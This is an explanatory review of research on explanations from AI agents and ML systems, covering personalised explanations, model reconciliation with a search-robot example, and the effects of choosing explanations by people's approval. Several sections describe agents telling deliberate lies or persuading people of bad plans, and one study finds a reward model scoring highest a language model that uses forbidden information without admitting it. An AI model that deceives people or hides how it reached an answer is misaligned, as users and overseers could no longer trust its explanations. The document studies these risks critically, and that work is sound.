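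Participants chose the personalised explanation in 56.95% of the individual comparisons, yet 92.05% of participants said at the end that they preferred it overall. The researchers suggest that people may have liked having control over the explanations, which could make them value the system more than its individual outputs. Some of the preference may also be for hearing any reason at all, since the researchers' example of a personalised explanation gives a reason for the move, that it leads to the shortest route, and their example of a basic explanation gives none.

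Participants were also more satisfied with the personalised explanations, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly differently between the two types. Boggess and colleagues attribute this partly to the simple maps. They did not test understanding objectively, for instance by asking people to predict the robot's next move.

People's menu choices were fairly uniform. Of the 88 people, 77 preferred "lefts and rights" to landmarks, 69 wanted all the information instead of only the important parts, and 67 wanted to hear about the whole map. A single default would have suited most of them. But 53 changed their choices at least once, so an agent that asks only at the start would soon have outdated answers.

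None of these questions were about individual corrections to a person's beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could be. To ask whether someone would rather hear about the wet floor or the new wall, the robot has to tell them about both. Direct questions can reveal preferences about kinds of facts, but not about a particular fact the person does not know yet.

### Inferring weights from past choices

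An agent can also infer weights from the choices people make between explanations. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, did this for rejected loan applications. Each counterfactual proposed changes to some of five features: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. Its cost was the sum, over the changed features, of

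wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ,

where xᵢ is the current value of feature i, x′ᵢ is the proposed value, and wᵢ is the weight. Dividing by the feature's range puts income and credit scores on a common scale.

An agent that guesses how much each feature matters to a person can predict their choices worse than one that weights every feature equally. This happened in a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, where the researchers set the weights by how difficult they thought each feature was to change. Participants chose the option that was easier according to these weights only about 36% of the time. They disagreed about what was difficult. One ranked credit score as the hardest of the five features to change, while another ranked it second easiest and education hardest.

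The main study learned each person's weights separately. In a first session, 41 participants chose between two counterfactuals in each of 25 imagined rejections. From these choices, the researchers estimated a strength β for each feature with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, and used −β as the feature's weight. In its basic form, the model gives the probability that option i beats option j as

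exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

In a second session, participants saw 15 new rejections, each with one option that was better by their personal weights and another that was better by the unweighted measure. On average, they chose the option favored by their personal weights 80.2% of the time.

Further questions in the second session showed that people had limits as well as weights. The interviewer gradually increased the change that a preferred option required, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income increases of more than 20%. A fixed weight per dollar or per point can't represent these limits.

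Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model. It first discards every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that the person will choose the remaining option with the lowest weighted cost. The researchers could test the second stage only on scenarios where both options were acceptable, and there were just 32 of these among the 369. The model predicted 27 of those choices correctly, or 84.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, even if the choices were independent. The researchers also acknowledge that they developed the model from the same data. The 80.2% figure is more reliable because it comes from choices made after the weights had been learned.

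The study measured how willing people said they were to act on a suggestion, not whether they understood how the lender's program worked. Its weights also represent the effort of raising an income or a credit score, which is different from the effort of understanding a fact about a robot.

Applying the method to model differences raises a further problem. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between weights, so adding the same constant to every weight leaves its predictions unchanged. But adding a positive constant penalises explanations with more facts, because it increases their total weight by more. On the three-route map, adding 4 to every weight raises the total for {n1, m2, s1} from 4 to 16 and the total for {d, s1} from 7 to 15, which makes the shorter explanation the preferred one. Comparisons between single facts can't show how much the person minds length, so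 the agent also needs to learn this, for example from choices between short and long explanations.

The other problem is that a fact stops being a model difference once the person has learned it. A lender can observe many choices about income, but a robot tells a person about a particular wall only once. The robot therefore has to generalise from other facts of the same kind, but weighting facts by kind made no difference in Fetch.

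### Asking a language model

A language model could supply weights without any data from the person. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) note that a search algorithm treats all successful edits to a planning model as equally likely, although people do not. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which edits were most reasonable. The language model proposed an edit itself in one setup and chose from candidates that a search had found in another. In a third, it ranked up to 20 edits, and the researchers used the ranking to weight the edits in the search.

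They set these costs so that each edit cost more than all the better-ranked ones together, as with costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A search with such costs would make all nineteen better-ranked edits rather than the one ranked last. This is a strong assumption for explanations, because it means that no reduction in length can make up for one implausible fact.

The researchers tested the language models on two repair problems: making an unsolvable task solvable, and making a given plan executable. With GPT-4's rankings, the search found 270 repairs for 564 unsolvable tasks, and 56 of those repairs (21%) were reasonable. For 563 tasks with plans that could not be executed, it found 375 repairs, and 278 (74%) were reasonable. When GPT-4 proposed the edits itself, 34% of its working repairs for unsolvable tasks and 54% of those for plans were reasonable. The two models tested are now several generations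 old, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

It matters more that Caglar and colleagues decided which edits were reasonable when they designed the tasks, and no participants judged them. For a cleaning robot with a blocked path, removing a chair or a table was reasonable and removing a wall was not. This makes sense for changing a room, but an explanation changes a person's beliefs, and the person may need to hear about the wall. The experiments did not cover explanations, so they did not test whether a highly ranked edit would help anyone understand a plan.

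Caglar and colleagues also note that the same plausibility judgments could help a program find believable lies, if a designer let the program depart from the agent's own model. They chose not to study this and saw little reason to build systems that lie more effectively.

Later work continues to use language models to repair planning models. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes model editing mainly as an aid to people who write planning models. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares language models of various sizes with a symbolic optimiser at repairing models written in PDDL, the standard planning language. It treats a repair as an explanation of why a plan failed, since the repair shows how the plan could have worked. Success at repairing models does not show that a language model can choose the correction a particular person needs.

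*Mind the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to adapting explanations to individuals. Its system, COMPASS, has a language model explain a plan and adjusts the model's instructions as the user responds. In one study, 32 participants judged whether the explanations followed requests about tone, format and level of detail. In a second, survey respondents judged whether explanations meant to be informative for a particular type of user seemed so. Because the studies measured compliance and opinion, an explanation could do well in both even if its reader couldn't say why the robot took a longer route.

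## What an explanation can give up to be preferred

The rules of model reconciliation determine which explanations an agent can choose from, and an importance weight affects only which of those it picks. When a designer drops one of these rules, the agent gains options that the person may like better but that are less valid. Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate most of these options with a single example.

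### The robot and the swimming pool

A robot is searching a damaged building. Its supervisor, Dave, is outside with the original blueprint and asks for a photo of the swimming pool. On the blueprint, the obvious routes go through a door between the engine room and the pool area. The robot plans to go through the pump and fan room instead, and Dave asks why. He doesn't know that rubble now blocks several passages and collapsed walls have opened new ones. Given this damage, the robot's plan is the best one.

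The robot needs at least two true corrections to explain this, each giving the location of some rubble. Once Dave has marked both locations on his map, it shows no better route than the robot's. A different pair of locations does the same and also rules out a route through a collapsed wall that Dave hasn't heard about. Both pairs are minimal explanations, but only the second is monotonic. A single false claim would also work, such as that the door doesn't exist or that rubble blocks it.

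The table orders the robot's options from least to most serious.

| Departure | Example | Rule the agent no longer follows | What the explanation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among equally good explanations | One pair of locations instead of another that is just as good | none | nothing |
| Leaving more false beliefs in place | Two locations, and none of the other damage | correct every difference | some of the reasons the agent used |
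| Giving up stability | A pair that doesn't cover the collapsed wall | the explanation must survive further true facts | stability |
| Giving a true reason the agent did not use | The rubble, when the robot was following a preset route | none, since no rule requires faithfulness | faithfulness |
| Denial | "There is no door" | remove only facts that the agent's model lacks | everything but completeness |
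| Invention | "Rubble blocks the door" | add only facts from the agent's model | everything but completeness |

### When every statement is true

An agent can choose by preference without giving anything up if the candidates are alike in every other respect, as the six three-fact explanations on the three-route map are. The two pairs in the pool example are equally short, but only one is stable. If Dave would rather hear about the rubble in the unstable pair, an agent that compares only lengths and weights will give him that pair, even though the stable one is just as short. When explanations tie on length, the agent still has to compare their stability to know whether choosing by preference sacrifices anything else.

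Omission, which means leaving a false belief uncorrected, is harder to avoid because a short explanation usually leaves some false beliefs in place. In the last scene of the example, Dave demands the whole truth, and the robot lists rubble and collapsed walls for hours.

None of the four properties of validity measures how many false beliefs an explanation leaves uncorrected. Two explanations can both be true, complete and stable even if one leaves Dave with three false beliefs and the other with ten. The difference matters when he uses his map for something else, such as directing a medic to another room. Chakraborti and colleagues defend omission by pointing out that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But Newton's physics works for almost everything a pupil will do with it, whereas Dave's map could be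 wrong about the next corridor he looks up.

The robot gives up stability when its explanation no longer has to remain adequate as further true facts emerge. Later that day, Dave notices the collapsed wall and asks why the robot didn't come in that way, and the robot has to add that this area is also blocked. Nothing it said earlier was false, but Dave has now needed three corrections when the right two would have been enough.

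An agent breaks no rule by giving a true reason that it did not use. Suppose the robot goes through the pump room because its programmers preset that route, which happens to be the best one. It can still work out which two corrections would justify the route and tell Dave about the rubble. This explanation is true and shows that the plan is good. But Dave will expect the robot to use the door once someone clears the rubble, when it will still take the preset route.

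*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, describes a harmless case and a more troubling one. In the first, a robot solves a maths problem with a complex formula but, when the user asks how, explains the solution with a figure that is easier to follow. The figure can help the user see that the answer is right, even though the robot didn't use it to find the answer. In the second, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it did so because the old cup was dirty. This explanation hides the breakage, even if the old cup was dirty.

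An unfaithful reason is arguably worse than an unstable one because Dave couldn't detect it by learning more about the building. He would have to learn something about the robot. The maths example suggests that this ranking doesn't always hold, though, since an unfaithful explanation can sometimes be more useful.

### Denial and invention

Let A be the set of facts in the agent's model and P the set of facts in the person's model. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, define an explanation as a set of additions E⁺ and a set of removals E⁻, where

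E⁺ ⊆ A ∖ P and E⁻ ⊆ P ∖ A.

Here A ∖ P means the facts in A but not in P, and P ∖ A means the facts in P but not in A. Denial breaks the rule on removals, because the robot removes a fact that both models contain, such as the existence of the door. Invention breaks the rule on additions, because the robot adds a fact that neither model contains.

Each true correction removes one difference between the models, and each false statement adds one. The honest explanation therefore leaves Dave with two fewer errors, while the claim about the door leaves him with one more. The false explanation is also unstable, because if Dave later sees the door, his map goes back to what it was before he asked, and on that map the robot's plan was not the best.

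A designer might still want false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that a lie could help the team, be shorter or easier to explain, or be easier for the person to accept. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) had already noted that using statements the robot knows to be untrue might make an explanation more concise. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds that a true explanation may take a human teammate too long to process.

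To generate denials, Chakraborti and Kambhampati replace the target of the search, normally the agent's model, with an empty model, so the agent can only remove facts from the person's model. Some of these removals may be honest, because the person's model can contain false beliefs. Sometimes the search finds nothing. In the Fetch example, the person doesn't think any action requires a tucked arm, and the robot can't create that requirement by removing preconditions or effects.

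Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that the line between denial and invention depends partly on how the designer writes the facts down. "Rubble blocks the door" is an invention if the model lists obstacles, because it adds a fact, but a denial if the model lists clear passages, because it removes one. It would be odd if the designer's choice of list made the sentence more or less serious.

A better reason for ranking invention last is that it can introduce things neither model can describe. In one version of the example, the robot urges Dave to flee, saying that a Wumpus (a monster from a grid puzzle used in AI teaching) is in the area. The claim explains the detour, but it also gives Dave a reason to do something he would otherwise never have considered.

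The agent may also be wrong about the facts. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns that a well-meant lie could have bad consequences because of a faulty sensor or an oversight, and that people may then judge the agent more harshly than they would for an honest mistake. An honest explanation is also easier to correct. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble, Dave can check when it tells him where it sees rubble, whereas telling him that there is no door hides the mistake.

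### The persuasion process

In all these cases, the robot's plan really is the best one in its own model. Even if Dave believes there is no door, he is right about the plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop this requirement too. Their "persuasion process" takes only the person's model and the agent's decision, and produces any model in which that decision is optimal. The definition no longer includes the agent's own model, so both the reasons and the conclusion can be false.

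Suppose nothing blocks the direct route and the robot took the long way by mistake. It can still say that rubble blocks the door, and Dave will accept a bad plan as a good one.

The robot might even mislead Dave without saying anything false. Suppose the rubble is real, but the collapsed wall has opened a clear shortcut that the robot failed to take. If the robot tells Dave only about the rubble, his map will still show the long route as the best one. Requiring the plan to be optimal in the agent's own model therefore protects the person in a way that requiring true statements alone does not.

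Persuasion can also be used to change what a person does. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Here the designer chooses what the user should come to believe, which can differ from the assistant's own beliefs.

### Why false explanations are harder to search for

Finding a short true explanation is already hard, although listing every difference always works. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a true explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, the agent has to find a set of corrections such that every better plan fails in the corrected model. Even checking one candidate set requires a search through the possible plans.

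In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) turn this structure into a contest between two planners. The first chooses the corrections, and the second tries to refute them by finding a shorter plan or showing that the original plan fails. Their method still requires every correction to agree with the agent's model. They report that most existing methods rely on blind search.

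True explanations must match the agent's model, so they can only select from the differences between the two models. Ten differences give 1,024 possible selections, however many facts the models share. An agent that may lie can add or remove any fact in either model. If each model has 30 facts and they share 25, there are still ten differences, but the 35 distinct facts allow about 34 billion possible models. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an upper bound that grows as 2^(|A| + |P|), which is looser because it counts the shared facts twice.

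A larger space doesn't always mean a longer search, however, because it may contain shorter explanations. Suppose the shortest true explanation has two corrections, and agents try explanations in order of length. A truthful agent will find it after examining at most 56 models: one with no edits, ten with one and 45 with two. If a single false statement would also work, an agent that may lie will find an explanation after at most 36 models, one with no edits and 35 with one. Telling the truth is computationally easier in the worst case, but that offers little protection against lying when a single false statement is enough.

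An agent that invents something outside both models has no list of candidates to choose from. Lin and Bercher (2021), in *Change the World*, study changes to a planning model that make a given plan work, but an invented explanation also has to be believable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing from story-writing programs, which use a database of word meanings to generate plausible new actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds language models as a source. A language model can generate a plausible falsehood without going through all the alternatives, so the size of the space is probably less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2019.

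### Asking first, or doing what the person expects

An agent can shorten an explanation by asking what the person already believes. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a robot that asks whether the person knows that a path has collapsed. When the person says yes, the robot has nothing left to explain.

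Suppose the pool robot isn't sure whether Dave already knows about one of the two piles of rubble. It can mention both, or it can ask first and then mention one or two. A standard search adds up the number of corrections needed after each possible answer, 1 + 2 = 3, which is more than the two needed without asking, so the robot doesn't ask. To encourage questions, the method gives less weight to the longer explanation. With the discount factor of 0.4 from the experiments, the total is 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, and the robot asks.

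This method shortened explanations only slightly in those experiments. The researchers simulated 15 problems and compared the method with a single explanation that would work for every model the person might have. The method's explanations were one fact shorter in seven problems and the same length in the other eight. In two of the seven, the program asked no questions, so asking can account for at most five of the shorter explanations.

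How much validity the explanation loses depends on the person's answer. If Dave already knows about some rubble, he loses nothing when the robot leaves it out. If his answers show that he hasn't heard about the collapsed wall, the robot can leave out the rubble behind it, but the explanation then holds only until he learns of the collapse. The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" tells the person about the collapse whatever they answer, while asking "Do you think the path is open?" does not.

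Dialogue can also make an explanation more reliable. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) proposes dialogue for robots that don't know the person's model, for instance because the person's beliefs have changed without the robot noticing.

The agent can also avoid the question altogether by doing what the person expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let an agent weigh this against explaining. It chooses a plan π and an explanation E that minimise

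|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*),

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) − C\* is the plan's extra cost in the agent's own model, and α sets how much that cost matters. A robot with little communication bandwidth, such as a Mars rover, might use a low α and do what people expect even when this is inefficient.

In the pool example, the robot could conform by climbing over the rubble, at some extra cost x. An honest robot will climb if αx is less than 2, the length of the honest explanation. If the designer allows lies and counts only their length, the robot will climb only if αx is less than 1. If αx is between 1 and 2, this robot will lie, while an honest one would climb.

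A robot that conforms says nothing false, but it leaves Dave's mistakes uncorrected. He still thinks the direct route is clear and might send someone else along it. He may also be wrong about the robot's purpose. Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine that the robot's real goal was to enjoy the pool. The route Dave expects it to take for a photo suits this goal equally well, so he has no reason to ask. Checking the four properties of validity can't reveal this problem because there is no explanation to assess.

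### Two meanings of "lie of omission"

The 2019 paper uses "lie of omission" to mean a denial, as when the robot says that there is no door. In everyday English, lying by omission means leaving something out, and researchers in this field have used the phrase that way too. Sreedharan and colleagues had already written that using questions to exploit what a person doesn't know "can be construed as a case of lying by omission".

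*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* uses "lies by omission" in both senses in a single section. It says that one could regard minimal explanations as lies by omission, since they may rely on the person's false beliefs. It also notes that the literature has used the phrase for lies that remove facts from a model. For its own discussion, it counts a statement as a lie only if the agent knows it is false.

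Confusing the two senses would make one of the 2019 paper's conclusions misleading. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers have to program deceptive behaviour explicitly, but a footnote makes an exception for what minimal explanations leave out. A robot won't deny that the door exists unless a designer allows it to. But the standard search looks for the fewest corrections, so by default the robot will leave some of Dave's false beliefs in place, which may or may not count as deception.

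Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask about preferred explanations while discussing these omissions, just after pointing out that minimal and monotonic explanations are not unique. There, "departing from a more valid explanation" most likely means correcting fewer false beliefs or giving up stability. Importance weights can lead an agent to do either under the existing rules, but not to deny that the door exists, because the search doesn't include that edit.

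## Effects of choosing explanations by approval

An agent that ranks explanations by how much people like them is using approval as a proxy, usually for how well an explanation serves those people. How much validity is lost depends on how closely approval follows validity among the explanations the agent can choose from.

### Selecting by a stand-in

Suppose each candidate explanation has a validity score and an appeal score, and a person's approval is the sum of the two. Appeal covers whatever makes people like an explanation without making it more valid, such as a reassuring tone. Validity consists of four properties, so a single score simplifies it, but one could define the score as the chance that the explanation still holds after the person learns the next true fact.

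Let v and p be the standard deviations of validity and appeal, and ρ the correlation between them. The correlation between approval and validity is then

r = (v + ρp) / √(v² + p² + 2ρvp).

If the scores follow a normal distribution and the agent picks the most approved of n candidates, the validity of its pick exceeds the average by r × eₙ standard deviations. eₙ is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws. The table gives the average change in validity, in standard deviations.

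| How the agent selects | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By validity itself | +0.56 | +1.54 | +2.51 |
| By approval, with appeal independent of validity and equally variable | +0.40 | +1.09 | +1.77 |
| By approval, with appeal twice as variable and correlated with validity at −0.6 | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.31 |

When appeal is independent of validity, it adds noise to the selection, but the agent still does better than it would by choosing at random. Choosing by approval does worse than choosing at random only if the more appealing explanations tend to be less valid and appeal varies more than validity. If appeal varies twice as much, this happens when the correlation between the two is below −0.5. Having more explanations to choose from then makes the result worse, because the agent can find ones with more appeal and less validity.

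None of this applies when all the candidates are equally valid, because choosing one over another then can't reduce validity. The six three-fact explanations on the three-route map are an example.

Where validity does vary, choosing explanations by approval could harm people in two ways. They may lose understanding, so that they know less about the task or can't predict what the agent will do next, or they may misplace their trust and accept a wrong decision. Either can happen without the other. Dave can rightly accept the robot's route to the pool while knowing very little about the damage, and someone can fully understand a navigation program's reasoning and still take a wrong turn on its advice. Most of the relevant experiments record whether people accept wrong answers, so they provide evidence mainly about misplaced trust.

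### Liking and performance in a driving task

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a small city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and gave a reason in one of three formats: a sentence, a picture of the road with the relevant parts highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the time, it recommended the opposite of the correct direction. Its explanation then included a clue, such as a mention of the weather or the radio, which the researchers had taught participants to treat as a sign of a malfunction.

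In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures, so the format they liked more worked better on that measure. But they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, and the researchers found no sign that individuals did best with the format they preferred.

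The second study had 60 participants and tested ways of choosing the format. The assistant kept a record of each person's mistakes with each format, and of whether they wanted to see that format again. From these records it built two sets of probabilities for choosing a format, d_P for preference and d_T for performance, and mixed them:

d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T.

The assistant also predicted which way the driver would turn. When it predicted the correct turn, it raised λ to give more weight to preference. When it predicted a mistake, it gave more weight to the formats that had helped that driver before. Each participant drove with this balanced assistant and with one alternative.

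| Alternative to the balanced assistant | Participants | Wrong advice accepted | Extra steps to the goal | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | less with balanced (p = 0.02) | fewer with balanced (p = 0.04) | more "yes" votes for preference only while driving (p = 0.02); no significant difference afterwards |
| Performance only | 24 | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
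| Random format | 12 | less with balanced (p = 0.03) | no significant difference | balanced, when asked afterwards (p = 0.04) |
| Sentences only | 12 | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

People who got the formats they asked for were happier with them at the time but followed more bad advice and took longer routes, as one would expect if approval is a poor stand-in for usefulness. But the evidence is thin because only 12 people made the comparison. The researchers ran 20 tests across the four comparisons, so about one would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance if nothing made any difference. Five tests reached it, including three in the comparison with preference alone.

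Some participants in Silva and colleagues' study recognised that the advice was wrong but followed it anyway, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time. This makes it doubtful that accepting wrong advice is a sign of not having understood an explanation, as Silva and colleagues assume. The result is better evidence of misplaced trust than of lost understanding.

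The assistant chose only the format of an explanation, so this study doesn't show whether a person does worse when an agent chooses which facts to mention according to that person's preferences. The balanced assistant also had an advantage that few real agents have, because it always knew the right turn and could count a driver's mistakes.

### Simple explanations seem more probable

Psychologists have long studied simplicity as one source of an explanation's appeal. A simple explanation is often, but not always, more probable than a complicated one, because each extra assumption could be false. Suppose a robot's lamp and drive belt have both stopped working. A wiring fault that occurs in 1 robot in 1,000 would explain both failures, as would a burnt-out bulb together with a worn belt. If the bulb and belt faults each occur independently in 1 robot in 20, they occur together in 1 in 400,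 so the two-fault explanation is two and a half times as likely as the wiring fault.

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people whether one disease or two explained an alien's symptoms. Participants took the frequencies of the diseases into account, but they needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour two diseases over one.

Later work limits the finding. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found that people care more about the number of causes left unexplained than about the total number of causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) found that people rating explanations of everyday matters tended to prefer those that cited more causal mechanisms. The preference for simplicity may be stronger when people are busy or tired. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*,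 cite earlier research in which people with limited mental resources were more likely to accept simple, coherent explanations without scrutiny.

The bias affects which of several rival hypotheses people believe. In model reconciliation, every correction is already true in the agent's model, so someone who prefers a short explanation at worst misses some facts, rather than choosing a less probable account of the world. The bias becomes more dangerous if a designer allows false statements, because a listener who treats simplicity as a sign of truth may find the single lie about the pool door more convincing than the two facts about rubble.

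### A provider's choice among conflicting accounts

The person who receives an explanation is often not the one whose approval determines which explanation is given. For example, a bank that explains why it rejected a loan application can choose among many machine learning explanations, and it has its own reasons to prefer some of them.

Many programs explain a prediction by feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. Different methods can give conflicting scores for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named "the disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations in this comparison were below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

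*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities, not because they make errors. Suppose an applicant earns €25,000. Her income may count against her compared with an average applicant, but it counts in her favour compared with someone who has no income. Both scores can be correct. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement about a single model to how each method hides a feature to measure its influence, and to how it treats features that act together. The methods are therefore not inconsistent in these cases, but the bank can still report whichever correct score suits it.

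A provider can also choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. The 76.8% includes pairs that shared two of the three features, so it can suggest more disagreement than there is. An applicant's sex might be among the top three features in one model but not in another, so a fairness audit could flag one model and pass the other. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model.

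Counterfactual explanations offer the same freedom within a single model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that rejects a woman's application and tells her she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She finds this reasonable, gets a raise, and succeeds when she reapplies two years later. She never learns that the program would have accepted her straight away if she had been a man. Her satisfaction could not have revealed the problem, because the explanation was true and following it worked.

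Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's own ranking rule. The lender in their first example prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have mentioned gender. But a provider could choose the rule after seeing the candidate explanations. In a second example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and adds a year to her age. It changes three features instead of two, but if the lender rescales the features and measures each counterfactual's distance from the applicant, it is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. Counting changes and measuring distance are both standard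 methods, so the lender can defend giving the explanation that hides gender.

Ties fall outside this definition as long as the provider breaks them by a fixed rule. Hinns and colleagues consider any such rule arbitrary and take frequent ties as a sign that the ranking is too coarse. They also conclude that an outside auditor can rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because counterfactuals vary so much even without it.

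These results show what a provider could do, but provide little evidence of how people react. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), the classic study of this question, found that people could come to trust a biased program when its explanation misrepresented how it worked, citing features that correlated with race and gender instead of race and gender themselves.

### When an explanation defends a wrong answer

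Danry and colleagues tested how much false explanations can change people's beliefs. They had 589 people in the United States rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation for it. Some labels were wrong, and their explanations supported the wrong answer. The language model GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers filtered them for quality.

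A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason had a smaller but clear further effect, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72.

The reasons had this effect on false headlines only when they made sense. When the reason did not logically support the verdict, belief was 0.35 points lower than when it did, about as much as the reason had added. Logical flaws made no significant difference for true headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a false reason.

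Participants also changed their ratings more after false explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Honest explanations may also have less room to move people's ratings if they already lean towards the right answer.

These explanations resemble the "persuasion process" in the swimming pool example, where both the reasons and the conclusion can be false. They show how much harm such persuasion can do, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that supports a good plan by picking true facts a person likes. Also, nobody in the experiment selected explanations by approval.

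*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer to measuring approval itself. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates difficult problems in maths, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw an explanation and rated whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The table gives percentages.

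| What accompanied the answer | Explanations rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 83.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 56.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |

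People accepted the most wrong answers with the kind of explanation they rated most helpful. An agent that chose among these four kinds by approval would pick that one, although two-sided arguments led to better verdicts. But the differences are small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 58.0% and 54.2% amounts to about four answers. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is more suggestive.

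One-sided arguments also led people to accept more right answers and to reach better verdicts overall than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their data, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% among those who saw one-sided arguments. The researchers attribute the high figure in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge. False trust was lowest, at 40.9%, among people who saw two-sided arguments.

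People's ratings of individual explanations also had no consistent relationship with how accurately they judged the answers. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. For both kinds of written argument, however, people judged more accurately when they found the explanation helpful.

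Participants in the study also rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 had worked. Those arguments could not report this, because a different language model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after R1 had produced the answers. R1's own full reasoning got the lowest rating. It may not be faithful either, but the comparison suggests that people's approval is a poor guide to faithfulness. The result shows a mistaken feeling of understanding, but the researchers didn't test what participants understood, so it's unclear whether anyone understood less.

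### Language models that learn from preferences

Language model developers select responses by approval on a large scale. They commonly train a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer, and use its scores to choose responses or train the language model. The reward model processes only the text of a response, so it cannot check whether the explanation matches how the language model reached its answer.

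Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up two tasks that exploit this blind spot. In one, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved maths problems with a prompt that contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose a pronoun to complete a sentence about someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers tested whether the model had used the forbidden information by removing it and checking whether the answers changed.

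For the maths task, the reward model gave high scores to correct answers and lower scores to answers that admitted using the solution. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to use the solution without admitting it. This is an example of the negative correlation in the calculation above, because admitting it makes an explanation more faithful but less appealing.

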